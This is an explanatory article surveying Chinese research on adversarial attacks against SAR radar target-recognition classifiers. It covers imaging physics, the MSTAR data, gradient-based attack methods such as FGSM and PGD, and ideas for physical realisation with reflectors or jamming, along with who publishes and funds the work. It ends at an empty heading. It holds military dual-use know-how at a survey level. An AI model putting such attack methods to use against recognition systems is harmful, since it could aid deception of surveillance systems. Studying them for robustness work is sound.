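# Chinese research on adversarial attacks against radar and remote-sensing target recognition

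## Radar target recognition and adversarial examples

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes gathered along a flight path into a detailed image, by day or night and through cloud. Aircraft and satellites carry it for mapping, environmental monitoring and military surveillance. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software assigns an object in sensor data to a class such as tank or truck. Over the past decade, deep neural networks, which learn the classes from labelled examples, have displaced older statistical methods in ATR research.

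In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a carefully designed change to a picture, too slight for a person to notice, can make a trained network name the wrong object. Researchers, many of them at Chinese universities and military academies, have since produced the same effect in radar images. *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a review from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, gives a typical case in which adding a faint pattern to a clean radar image of a self-propelled howitzer makes the network report a bulldozer with high confidence. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the added pattern is called the perturbation. How much such a case matters outside the laboratory depends on what the attacker had to know and on whether the change was made to a computer file or to the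 radar echo itself.

### How the radar forms an image

Unlike a camera, synthetic aperture radar (SAR) transmits its own microwaves and records the echoes, so its images do not depend on daylight or weather (Moreira, Prats-Iraola and colleagues, *A Tutorial on Synthetic Aperture Radar*, 2013). The delay of each echo gives the distance to the object that reflected it. In its technical documentation, the radar satellite operator ICEYE calculates that a simple pulse lasting a millionth of a second is 300 metres long, so two objects less than 150 metres apart in range blur into one. Modern radars instead sweep the pulse through a band of frequencies. The resolution is then c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the width of the band, so a wider band gives finer detail.

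Resolution along the flight path is harder to get. A radar beam spreads with distance, and only a long antenna keeps it narrow. Nobody can build one long enough, so the side-looking radars that came before SAR had resolutions of hundreds of metres, even from aircraft. SAR solves the problem by moving a small antenna, recording echoes at many positions, and combining them as though one long antenna had received them. In an example from European Space Agency course slides (ESA, 2021), a satellite at 600 kilometres carries a 5-metre antenna working at 10 GHz, which gives a beam 0.35 degrees wide. The satellite moves at 7 kilometres a second, so a spot on the ground stays in the beam for about half a second. In that time the satellite travels 3.6 kilometres, which is the length of the synthetic antenna.

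The processor has to add the echoes coherently, using the phase of each echo (where the wave is in its cycle) as well as its strength. For a given spot, it corrects every echo for the changing distance between the spot and the antenna. Echoes from that spot then line up and reinforce one another, while echoes from elsewhere mostly cancel. In the ESA example, a single point on the ground produces about 1,500 samples along the track and 30,000 in range, and the processor compresses them all into one small bright dot. Anyone who wants to change a pixel in a SAR image from the ground therefore has to change the series of echoes that form it.

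### What a vehicle looks like

Flat armour reflects microwaves much as a mirror reflects light, sending most of the energy away from the radar, while corners and edges send it back. A tank therefore appears as a handful of bright points, called scattering centres, with little outline between them. Typical examples are the trihedral, where three plates meet as in the corner of a box, and the dihedral, where two plates meet along a line. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) explain that at high frequencies the whole echo is close to the sum of the echoes from the individual centres. The radar's limited bandwidth and viewing angle spread even a perfect point beyond a single pixel, into fainter side-lobes around the peak.

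The vehicle also blocks the beam, leaving a dark shadow on the ground behind it. If the radar points 15 degrees below the horizontal, an object two metres high casts a shadow about seven metres long. Peng and colleagues treat the target and its shadow as the regions that carry most of the structural information. The rest of the picture is speckle, a graininess caused by coherent adding. Each patch of grass holds many tiny reflectors, whose echoes may reinforce each other in one pixel and cancel in the next.

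*Deep Learning as Applied in SAR Target Recognition and Terrain Classification* (Xu, Wang and Jin, 2017) compares SAR imaging with ordinary photography. A photograph arranges a scene by vertical and horizontal angle, while a SAR image arranges it by distance from the radar and position across the line of sight. A camera adds up energy, while SAR adds up waves with their phase. A SAR image also changes with the viewing direction, because a small turn of the vehicle changes which corners reflect the signal back to the radar.

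In *SAIPAS*, a study from Adelaide, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) argue that because people find SAR images hard to read, the victim probably relies on software, and the attacker has less need to hide the change from human eyes. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), by contrast, reports that SAR images are sparse, with information in only a few places, and that an effective perturbation often has to be more visible than it would be in a photograph. The two claims are compatible, since an analyst may easily see a stray bright dot on dark grass without knowing that it does not belong there, and the dot's visibility hardly matters if no analyst checks the image.

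### From a scene to a label

Radar target recognition begins with detection. An image taken from an aircraft may cover several square kilometres, and software searches all of it for spots that stand out from clutter such as trees, rocks and buildings. *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018), a survey, describes detection as the front-end stage, whose quality affects everything after it. The system then cuts out a small image, called a chip, around each candidate and discards chips that contain only clutter. A classifier scores each remaining chip for every class it has learned and labels the chip with the highest-scoring class.

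Most of the attack experiments concern only this last step. Each chip already has a vehicle in the middle, and the classifier must choose one of ten vehicle types, with no option for background. An attack can therefore change the vehicle's label but cannot make the classifier miss the vehicle. Some networks also perform earlier steps. *SAVERS* (2018) describes one that accepts a scene of any size and gives the position and class of each target, with background as an eleventh class. The network's classifier labelled 2,624 of 2,662 test chips correctly (98.6%), and some of its errors were vehicles labelled as background. Gao and colleagues note that SAR systems often combine detection and recognition in one model, and in 2023 they listed attacks on such models among the field's open problems.

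The chain can also run inside the radar. Sandia, an American national laboratory, describes an identifier that works in near real time on the electronics that form the image and supports 34 military ground vehicles. Its developers trained it entirely on synthetic images computed from CAD models. Such a system sends no image file to a separate computer where an outsider might alter it.

The most common classifier in this literature is A-ConvNet, which Xu Feng's group at Fudan University in Shanghai designed for SAR chips. It is a convolutional network, so its first layer slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each position matches each filter. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output. Older networks end with fully connected layers, which need many weights because every input feeds every output. A-ConvNet omits these and uses only five convolutional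 layers, because radar data is scarce and a large network can memorise a small training set. A-ConvNet has 303,498 parameters by Peng and colleagues' count, while ResNet50, a standard network for photographs, has 23.5 million and the older VGG11 has 128.8 million.

The small network is no less accurate than larger ones. Xu and colleagues reported 99.13% accuracy on the ten-class test described below. Their network classified all 196 T-72 images correctly and did worst on the BTR-60, with 188 of 195 correct. Peng and colleagues trained their own copy and got 98.1%, the same as VGG11 and better than ResNet50's 96.4%.

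### MSTAR and the ship images

Nearly all these figures come from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public American set of SAR images. *Exploring Deep Learning Methods for Classification of SAR Images* (2023) dates the two collections to September 1995 and November 1996, with funding from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the US Air Force. A Sandia sensor took the images in X band, at a wavelength of about three centimetres and a resolution of one foot. Peng and colleagues list a bandwidth of 0.59 GHz, which gives a range resolution of about 25 centimetres by the formula c/2B. Each chip measures 128 by 128 pixels, and the images show a vehicle from all sides in steps of about one degree.

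Researchers usually train on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal (the depression angle) and test on images taken at 15 degrees. Peng and colleagues give the composition as follows.

| Vehicle | Kind | Training images (17°) | Test images (15°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | self-propelled howitzer | 299 | 274 |
| BMP-2 | armoured carrier | 233 | 195 |
| BRDM-2 | armoured carrier | 298 | 274 |
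| BTR-60 | armoured carrier | 256 | 195 |
| BTR-70 | armoured carrier | 233 | 196 |
| D7 | bulldozer | 299 | 274 |
| T-62 | tank | 299 | 273 |
| T-72 | tank | 232 | 196 |
| ZIL-131 | truck | 299 | 274 |
| ZSU-234 | air-defence gun | 299 | 274 |
| Total | | 2,747 | 2,425 |

Totals can differ slightly between papers. *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2018) leaves out five BTR-60 test chips, for a total of 2,420. In this split each class has a single serial number, so the T-72 in the test images is the same tank as in the training images, seen at an angle two degrees shallower.

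Kechagias (2020) limited the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* to MSTAR because the data set had become the field's major benchmark. Research on attacks depends on it even more, with 13 of the 14 studies of attacks on SAR classifiers that Gao and colleagues tabulate using MSTAR. This makes results easy to compare but ties them to one data set that is suspected of bias. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* reports that some methods still classify MSTAR images well when the target is hidden.

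Two sets of ship images add some variety. One of the 14 studies uses OpenSARShip alongside MSTAR. FUSAR-Ship labels images from the Chinese radar satellite Gaofen-3 using AIS, the identity signals that ships broadcast by radio. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Neural Network-based Image Recognition Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2021), another NUDT review, illustrates perturbations on a subset of FUSAR-Ship.

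### What makes an input adversarial

The definition starts from the way a network learns. Let x be an image, y its true label and f the classifier. A loss function L measures how badly the classifier's output fits the label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class: about 0.01 if that probability is 99%, and about 4.6 if it is 1%. Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to bring the loss down. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to push the loss up. With δ for the perturbation and ε for the largest size allowed, the attacker's problem is:

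maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The attack succeeds if the class with the highest score for x + δ is no longer y. An attack can raise the loss without succeeding, because a classifier can lose much of its confidence and still be right. Some methods instead look for the smallest δ that changes the label. The first approach measures how often a model fails when the change is held to a fixed size limit, and the second measures how small a change is enough to make it fail. A fooling rate (the share of test images that the model misclassifies after the attack) therefore means little without the size limit used.

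Most methods find δ using the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets slightly brighter. The attacker changes the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss, in one step or many small ones, and keeps them within the valid range. Researchers still disagree about why such small changes have such a large effect. Peng and colleagues list several hypotheses. One is that networks behave almost linearly, so thousands of tiny changes in the right directions add up. Another is that the boundary between two classes is tilted in the high-dimensional space of images and passes close to ordinary examples.

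The subscript p in the formula specifies how to measure the perturbation's size, and three choices are common. L0 counts the pixels that change, however much each one changes. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it measures the perturbation's total energy. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel.

The L0, L2 and L∞ norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. A-ConvNet accepts chips of 88 by 88 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of such a chip by 0.03 gives an L0 of 7,744, an L2 of about 2.6 and an L∞ of 0.03. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 on all three. The single-pixel change is smaller by L0 and L2 but more than thirty times larger by L∞.

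Sun and colleagues tabulate results from a ship-recognition test. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, altered 97% of the pixels, none by more than 16 grey levels on a scale of 255. A one-pixel attack altered about two pixels in 100,000, but changed them by the full 255 levels. Structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, equals 1 for identical images. It was 0.08 for the one-step attack, 0.90 for the one-pixel attack and 0.96 for the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a minimal perturbation. A change of 16 levels may go unnoticed in an ordinary photograph, but it is easy to see when spread over a mostly dark radar image, which supports the point in *SRAW-Attack* about visibility. So "imperceptible" describes only some attacks on SAR images, and a small L∞ is not enough to identify them.

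### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its weights, so it can compute the gradient exactly. A black-box attack uses no knowledge of the model's weights or structure. Gao and colleagues add a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the network's type and structure but not its weights.

Black-box attacks vary considerably in difficulty. If the attacker can submit images and read the model's outputs, thousands of queries may substitute for the missing gradient. Without that access, the attacker has to use a transfer attack, which involves training or borrowing a surrogate model, computing the perturbation on it, and relying on the unknown model to make the same mistake. Only the transfer attack resembles a military encounter. According to Gao and colleagues, neither side in non-cooperative recognition has prior information about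 the other, and the attacker gets no feedback. Yet nine of the 14 studies in their table assume white-box access throughout, while two test both settings and three test only black-box attacks.

All these attacks take place when the model is in use. Tampering with the training data so that the model learns a hidden fault is a separate problem. In 2023, Gao and colleagues knew of no public work on it for radar images.

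Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong answer, so it only has to raise the loss on the true class. A targeted attack tries to make the model pick a class the attacker has chosen, and it lowers the loss on that class until its score exceeds the true class's score. With ten vehicle types, nine outcomes count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack. Twelve of the 14 studies tried only untargeted attacks.

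The usual formula for a fooling rate counts every error equally. Mistaking a T-72 for a T-62 counts as much as mistaking it for a bulldozer, though the first error would hardly matter to a commander. The choice of test images also affects the rate. A model that misclassifies 3% of clean images would start with a fooling rate of 3% before any attack. Peng and colleagues avoided this by using 1,000 images, 100 per class, that all eight of their models had classified correctly beforehand.

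### Three levels of realism

In the least realistic attacks, the attacker alters the finished image file, changing any pixel by up to a limit ε, and feeds the result directly to the classifier. Outside a laboratory, the attacker would need access to the data between the radar and the recognition software. The field began with these experiments because they are easy to run and reveal how fragile a model is. They provide almost no evidence about whether a vehicle on the ground could produce the same pattern, because the pixel changes ignore the side-lobes of real scatterers and the geometry of the radar.

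Stricter experiments still alter a file, but allow only changes that fit a scattering formula. This is usually the attributed scattering centre model (ASCM), which calculates the echo of a corner or edge from its position, strength, shape and orientation. The resulting perturbation looks like something a radar might record. Lemeire and colleagues call such examples "realistic", but caution that a physics-based model is a step towards a physical attack and does not guarantee one, since it does not determine what object to put where.

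The most demanding experiments alter the target, its surroundings or the echo before the radar forms its image, then pass the result through the whole imaging process. These attacks are scene-level, while the other two kinds are image-level. Scene-level attacks are a more serious threat because the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computers, but they are much harder to carry out. A camera can record an optical perturbation directly from a printed surface, whereas a radar perturbation, as Gao and colleagues point out, has to build up as coherent energy in the target's echo. These designs most often use metal corner reflectors, though some use jamming transmitters or surfaces with adjustable reflection.

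Lemeire and colleagues observe that the literature uses "physical adversarial attack" for work that exists only in simulation, and they use the term the same way for any attack limited to physically realisable settings. As of November 2025, they knew of no attack that anyone had physically demonstrated against a SAR system. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, a Fudan paper from April 2026, Zhang, Qin and Wang design a patch that weakens part of the radar return in a way that matches electronic jamming. The patch targets a detector instead of a chip classifier. They claim "strong potential for physical realization", but the jammer still has to be built and tested against a radar in flight.

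## Who publishes this research, and how much of it concerns defence

Many of the published attacks on radar target recognition come from a small number of Chinese groups, some at military institutions. An author's affiliation doesn't show whether anyone uses the results or which side they are meant to help. Some further evidence comes from the funders, the gaps that reviewers see in the field, and the balance between attack and defence papers.

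### Institutions and funders

Three teams at NUDT, a university of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have written reviews of the subject. Gao and colleagues work at its College of Electronic Science and Technology. One of them, Gong Zhenghui, lists radar countermeasures and anti-jamming among his research interests. Sun and colleagues include four authors from an NUDT state key laboratory that studies how complex electromagnetic environments affect electronic systems, and one from the Beijing Institute of Remote Sensing Information. The third team, at the College of Systems Engineering, wrote *A Review of Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Image Classification* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which covers how to measure the robustness of image classifiers in general.

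Li Haifeng's group is at Central South University, a civilian university also in Changsha. Gao and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Li's group with the first empirical analysis of adversarial examples on radar data sets. Li is also a corresponding author of the newest of the three reviews compared below.

Researchers at Fudan University work on both target recognition and attacks against it. Xu Feng, whose group designed A-ConvNet, was the responsible editor for the reviews by Sun and by Gao. Qin Weibo and Wang Feng, who wrote the Fudan attenuation patch paper with a third author, had earlier published an attack based on scattering centres. Xidian University in Xi'an accepted a doctoral thesis in 2020 on recognising aircraft by radar and attacking the recogniser. The Beijing Institute of Technology's research portal lists *Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack on Synthetic Aperture Radar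 (SAR) Image Recognition*, a study by Zheng, Han and colleagues.

Fewer groups work in this field than the number of papers suggests. Three groups account for eight of the 14 attacks on radar images that Gao and colleagues tabulate. Sun Hao is an author of three of the eight, Peng Bowen of another three and Zhang Fan of the other two.

The usual funder is the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the main state funder of basic research. It supported the reviews by Sun, by Gao, and by Li and colleagues; the Li review also received money from Hunan province's science and technology innovation programme. The NSFC also funded *Optimal adversarial sample generation method in SAR ATR*, an attack study by Su, Quan and colleagues in press at the *Journal of Radars*. None of these papers lists a military grant, but this is weak evidence that the research has a civilian purpose, because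 funding statements name outside grants and would not normally include the salaries and laboratories that a military university pays for itself.

### Three reviews of the field

The *Journal of Radars* published reviews in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and defence takes up less of each one than of the one before.

Sun and colleagues (2021) cover optical and SAR image recognition, mainly from the viewpoint of someone who has to keep a recogniser working. They describe the risks at five stages of a system's life, from planning, when a developer may adopt a pre-trained model with a hidden fault, to deployment, when the hardware or operating system may be compromised. They then review attacks, defences and ways of measuring robustness.

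They name three gaps. First, researchers have not settled why adversarial examples exist. Second, adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels) is slow and needs large amounts of labelled data, so they want methods that learn from unlabelled images. Third, they want work on several sensors at once, since a disguise designed for a camera may stand out on radar. They also ran a test in which they altered one pixel at the same position in paired optical and SAR images of land cover. Accuracy fell from 92.36% to 30.98% on the optical images and from 81.24% to 42.07% on the SAR images. The images were only 32 pixels square and showed terrain types such as forest and water, so the test shows that a joint attack is possible in principle but gives little evidence about vehicles.

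Gao and colleagues (2023) restrict themselves to radar but add a second kind of data, the high-resolution range profile (HRRP), a one-dimensional signature that shows echo strength along the line of sight. Their overall verdict is that the work remains mostly at the level of algorithms and is still far from practical use. Besides attacks on detectors, they list four open problems:

- Nobody had proposed a defence for range profiles. Gao and colleagues suggest borrowing from speech recognition, which also deals with one-dimensional signals that unfold over time.
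- A military recogniser may have only a handful of images of a foreign vehicle, so its developers often start from a model that somebody else has trained. That model could contain a backdoor, a hidden fault that a particular pattern triggers.
- Existing detectors of adversarial examples cannot tell an attack from a vehicle type that the model has never seen. An operator would want to discard the attack and add the new vehicle to the training set.
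- Attackers have no reliable way to produce their patterns in a real radar echo, or to make one pattern work against radars of different resolution.

*A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) identifies two flaws in earlier attacks, both concerning realism. Researchers had applied scattering formulas to finished images without following the radar's imaging process, so the attacks were only "pseudo-physical", and they could not work in three dimensions. Ruan and colleagues propose changing how the target reflects, or transmitting interference with finely controlled strength and phase, and they test such ideas in simulation.

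The criticism also supports the reviewers' own research programme. In March 2024, Cui, Duan and colleagues had dismissed earlier work as "pseudo physics" in *SAR-AE-SFP*, which introduced their own method, and four of that paper's six authors also signed the review. The complaint is still credible, because a different team, Gao and colleagues, had listed physical realisation as an open problem the year before.

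### Counting attacks and defences

Gao and colleagues summarise the literature in tables that list 14 attacks on two-dimensional radar images, four attacks on range profiles and nine defences. The study by Peng and colleagues is listed as both an attack and a defence, so the tables cover 26 different papers.

Judging by the authors' names, two of the defences are not Chinese: a 2020 paper by Inkawhich, Davis, Majumder and colleagues, and a 2021 paper by Wagner, Panati and Brüggenwirth. All the attacks have authors with Chinese names. Another defence, from Sun Hao's team, was tested only on optical aerial photographs. For consistency, a count that excludes it should also exclude the same team's attack on images of land cover. The table below applies these exclusions one after another.

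| Entries counted | Attacks | Defences | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Without range profiles | 14 | 9 | 1.6 |
| Also without the optical and land-cover studies | 13 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Also without the two non-Chinese defences | 13 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Also with Peng and colleagues counted only as an attack | 13 | 5 | 2.6 |

Attacks outnumber defences under every counting rule, but the exact ratio means little because a three-page conference paper counts as much as the long journal article by Peng and colleagues. The tables are also incomplete. Gao and colleagues cite a 2021 attack by Du Chuan and Zhang Lei in their text but omit it from their table, while Ruan and colleagues include it in theirs.

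Ruan and colleagues list 46 attack methods from 42 papers. Forty-one of the methods alter the finished image, and five use a scattering model. One of the 42 papers, by Inkawhich and colleagues, used a known attack to test a protective training method, so reviewers could count it as research on either attacks or defences. Gao and colleagues classify it as a defence.

These tables contain no defences, so they cannot bring the ratio up to date. A web search worded for attacks on SAR recognition finds several more recent studies:

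- Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fast sparse adversarial attack for synthetic aperture radar target recognition*, aimed to cut the long computing time of attacks that alter only a few pixels.
- *Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* reports an average fooling rate of 35.81% across ten classifiers.
- Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMo-IABA*, describe a backdoor attack on SAR classifiers, of which the Gao review had found no example.

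Attack research has continued. It is unknown whether defence research has kept pace, because a search for attacks would miss most of it. A fair update would need matching searches for both, using the same databases and dates.

Sun and colleagues list 32 attack methods and 60 defences from the general literature on image recognition, almost the reverse of the radar ratio. The comparison is rough because they chose typical methods rather than counting them all. One reason for the difference may be that a few attacks can be used to test many defences. In their table, the fast gradient sign method is among the test attacks for 47 of the 60 defences.

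### Why attacks outnumber defences

One possible explanation is that attacks are easier to publish. An attack paper can succeed by showing that an undefended model fails, while a defence paper has to show that the model survives several kinds of attack and still classifies clean images well. Sun and colleagues say a proper evaluation should include worst-case tests, targeted and untargeted attacks, and transfer attacks. Early radar attacks also needed little new theory. Gao and colleagues note that researchers treated the radar image as a greyscale photograph and reused optical methods, and that some attacks on range profiles required only a change to the input dimensions.

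Difficulty of testing cannot be the whole explanation, because defences are just as hard to test on photographs, and Sun and colleagues found many of those to list. Novelty may matter more. According to Gao and colleagues, radar defences are mostly borrowed from optical ones, which leaves less new material for a paper. Radar attacks raise a problem that optical research never had to solve, which is how to find a perturbation that a radar echo could produce. That would give researchers who work on attacks more new papers to write, though nobody appears to have tested this explanation against rejection rates or authors' own accounts.

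Another explanation is that the attack papers are a form of defence research, since a developer has to find a weakness before repairing it. Sun and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers simulate attacks on their model, measure the damage and then strengthen the model. Some attack papers fit this explanation. The abstract of *Physics-Oriented Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Target Recognition* mentions wartime reconnaissance and environmental monitoring as uses of recognition software, and presents the attack as a threat to the security of SAR systems.

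In the tables of Gao and colleagues, only one of the 18 attack studies, by Peng and colleagues, is also listed as a defence. If most of this research aimed to fix weaknesses in recognition systems, more of the papers should include a fix. Some authors make no defensive claim at all. Du Chuan and colleagues call their range-profile attack "a practical deceptive jamming method" in the paper's title, and Ruan and colleagues say their techniques are meant to counter recognition algorithms. A defensive motive probably explains some of the attack papers, but it does not remove the imbalance between attack and defence.

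Finally, the missing defences may be secret. An attack on the American MSTAR images reveals nothing about Chinese equipment, while a defence built for a radar in service might reveal how that radar recognises targets. Yet military institutions do publish research on defences. Sun Hao's team at NUDT produced two of the nine defences in the tables, and Zhang Zhiwei, the second author of the Gao review, is the first author of two more. *A survey on adversarial training for robust learning*, by Sui, Wang and colleagues, has a corresponding author at the PLA Naval Aviation University. So there is no general ban on publishing such work. Secret research on particular systems may well exist, but it would not appear in a count of public papers.

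### What an affiliation says about purpose and use

The words "attack" and "defence" here refer to the classifier, which can be misleading in a military setting. Fooling an enemy's recogniser to hide a tank counts as an attack even though it protects the tank, while work on defence may improve a weapon's ability to find targets by hardening its recogniser. The share of papers on defence therefore doesn't show how defensive a country's intentions are.

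Some groups work on both attacks and defences. The tables of Gao and colleagues list three attacks and two defences by Sun Hao's team. In its review, the team aims to make recognition more robust, but also notes that a specially designed pattern on the outside of a target can evade automatic recognition more cheaply and flexibly than traditional electromagnetic stealth. The same knowledge serves both purposes, and an NUDT affiliation does not show which one is intended.

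An affiliation with a military university is much better evidence of interest than of deployment. When several teams there spend years on a problem, somebody at the university presumably thinks it matters. But the staff also do basic research, supervise students and publish on public data, so showing that a method had entered service would require other evidence, such as a purchase contract, a record of field trials or a description of the equipment that uses it.

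## Image experiments with full access to the classifier

Most standard white-box methods rely on the gradient, but they differ in their number of steps and in their definition of a small change.

### One step or many

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. It calculates the gradient once, then makes every pixel brighter or darker by the full allowance ε, whichever raises the loss:

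x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" reduces each entry to +1 or −1.

A linear model shows why such a crude step works. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of the 7,744 pixels in an 88 by 88 chip, the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Changing one pixel by 2/255, or two grey levels, moves the score by about 0.00008. If every pixel changes by two levels in the harmful direction, the effects add up:

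7,744 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.61

Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. If all the weights had the same size, noise with random signs would typically move the score by about 0.007, 88 times less than the calculated pattern does. A classifier can therefore work well under ordinary noise and still fail against a calculated pattern that is no stronger.

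A change of 0.61 is enough to change the label only if the true class was ahead by less than that. In a two-class model with the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, a lead of 0.61 means the model is about 65% confident. A model that is 99% confident has a lead of about 4.6, and to overcome that the attacker would need to change every pixel by about 15 grey levels.

Real networks are not linear, so the gradient at the clean image is a reliable guide only close to that image. Iterative methods take a small step, recalculate the gradient and step again. The best known is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues described in 2017. It usually starts from a random point within the size limit and repeats

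xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

where α is the step size and Π pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the valid brightness range. PGD needs a new gradient for every step, but it generally finds a more harmful perturbation than FGSM under the same limit. A model that survives only FGSM has passed an easy test.

### Searching for the smallest change

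Whereas FGSM and PGD are designed to increase the classifier's error as much as possible with a change of fixed size, DeepFool, published in 2016, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. For a linear two-class model, the distance from an image to the boundary between the classes is exactly the true class's lead in score divided by the L2 norm of the weights. With ten vehicle types, DeepFool treats the network as linear near the image, estimates the distance to each of the nine boundaries, and moves the image towards the nearest one. It repeats this until the label changes.

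The Carlini and Wagner attack of 2017 turns the same aim into one quantity to minimise:

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

The function g is positive while the true class leads and reaches zero once another class overtakes it. The constant c sets the weight given to changing the label relative to keeping δ small, and the method tries several values of c. This takes much more computation than DeepFool but often finds a smaller perturbation. Both methods continue until the label changes, so a very high fooling rate against an undefended network is unsurprising, and the size of the perturbation is the more useful result.

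Sparse attacks instead limit the number of pixels changed. The Jacobian saliency map attack ranks pixels by their influence on the classifier's scores and changes the most influential ones. The one-pixel attack works without gradients. It uses differential evolution, which combines candidate positions and brightnesses over many rounds and keeps those that disrupt the classification most. SparseFool, from 2019, searches for a few pixels that together move an image across a decision boundary.

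The linear example suggests that sparse attacks should be weak. Changing eight pixels of average weight, each by the whole brightness range, would move the score by only 0.08. To match the 0.61 of the full-image attack, those pixels would need nearly eight times the average weight. So when changing a few pixels does fool a network, its output probably depends heavily on a few places in the image. That is plausible for radar, where a few bright points carry much of the information about a vehicle.

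### The first radar studies

Wan and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Huang and colleagues that used FGSM and an iterative version of it to show that SAR images are vulnerable. That paper predates the 2021 study by Li Haifeng's group at Central South University, which Gao and colleagues regard as the first of its kind.

Li's group ran untargeted white-box attacks on five families of network designed for photographs: VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, GoogLeNet and Inception. The group used images from MSTAR and a second radar dataset, and limited how much any one pixel could change. Gao and colleagues report that the group found feature-rich images easier to disturb, and that the wrong labels were concentrated in a few classes.

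*The Research for the Robustness of SAR Ship Identification CNN*, an early attack study with a clear defensive purpose, tested attacks based on gradients, class boundaries and black-box methods. Slight changes to the images easily fooled most of the common convolutional networks tested. The researchers also used visualisation to examine how the networks reached their answers, then used the findings to strengthen the networks.

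Gao and colleagues also describe an early study, by Wang Lulu and colleagues in 2021, which found that more complex networks were easier to fool. Gao and colleagues write that the study evaluated mainstream networks, but their table lists only a custom-built one for it, so it is unclear which networks were compared.

More recent figures, from *SRAW-Attack* (2026), do not support a simple rule. The paper gives white-box FGSM results on MSTAR for eight networks, as a baseline for its own method. Two of them, Swin-T and ViT, are transformers, which relate patches of an image to one another, and the other six are convolutional.

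| Network | Fooling rate under FGSM |
|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 83.48% |
| VGG | 79.11% |
| Swin-T | 73.97% |
| ViT | 71.76% |
| ConvNeXt | 65.43% |
| ResNet | 64.51% |
| DenseNet | 60.89% |
| PyramidNet | 58.83% |
| Average | 69.75% |

VGG did much worse than DenseNet, even though VGG is a plain chain of layers and DenseNet connects each layer to many later ones. ResNeXt and PyramidNet both extend ResNet, but they ranked at opposite ends of the table. "Complex" is also ambiguous here, because VGG has a simple layout but a very large number of weights.

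The experiment split the MSTAR images randomly, with a 3:1 ratio of training to test images, instead of separating them by the radar's depression angle. Many test images therefore closely resemble training images, so it would be unwise to compare these rates with figures from the standard split. The rates do show how much damage a single gradient step can still do in 2026, more than a decade after Goodfellow and colleagues published the method.

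### Errors fall into a few classes

The clustering of wrong labels has held up better. Researchers call it attack selectivity, a term that *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition* (2019) had already used for optical images. That study used features from the network's last fully connected layer to measure the distance from each image to the centre of each class. Its explanation is that an attack tends to push an image into a class with similar features, and that images near a boundary are the easiest to push. DeepFool is designed to push an image across the nearest boundary. An untargeted gradient attack may have the same result because a neighbouring class is the easiest wrong label to reach.

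Peng and colleagues found the same pattern on MSTAR. Under their attack, images of each vehicle type were mostly misclassified as one of two to five other types. Altered images of the D7 bulldozer, for example, were usually classified as a ZIL-131 truck, a ZSU-234 air-defence gun or a T-62 tank, across different attacks and networks. If the network misclassified one type as another, the reverse error was often common too. Peng and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the distribution of the MSTAR data and ultimately in the vehicles themselves, and that attacks could help non-experts learn which vehicles look alike in radar images.

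*An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* reports the same three wrong labels for the D7. This adds only limited confirmation, since Peng Bowen's team wrote both papers and used MSTAR for both. Two to five labels is also a fairly loose cluster when only nine wrong labels are possible. Some researchers suspect that classifiers partly recognise MSTAR vehicles by their backgrounds. If so, the similarity between classes may be unrelated to the vehicles.

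*Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images* (2022) tested universal perturbations, which are single patterns that an attacker adds to every image, on optical images. With one pattern added, the network VGG19 assigned more than 88% of a 38-class validation set to three classes. The paper compares this effect to a targeted attack.

This differs from the results on MSTAR, where each vehicle type has its own set of likely errors. In the optical test, the network assigned images of many kinds to the same few classes, perhaps because the pattern itself had features of those classes. Similarity between the original targets cannot fully explain that result. In both cases, the errors from an untargeted attack may be fairly predictable, but the likely wrong label may not be useful to someone planning a deception.

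### Changes made for radar

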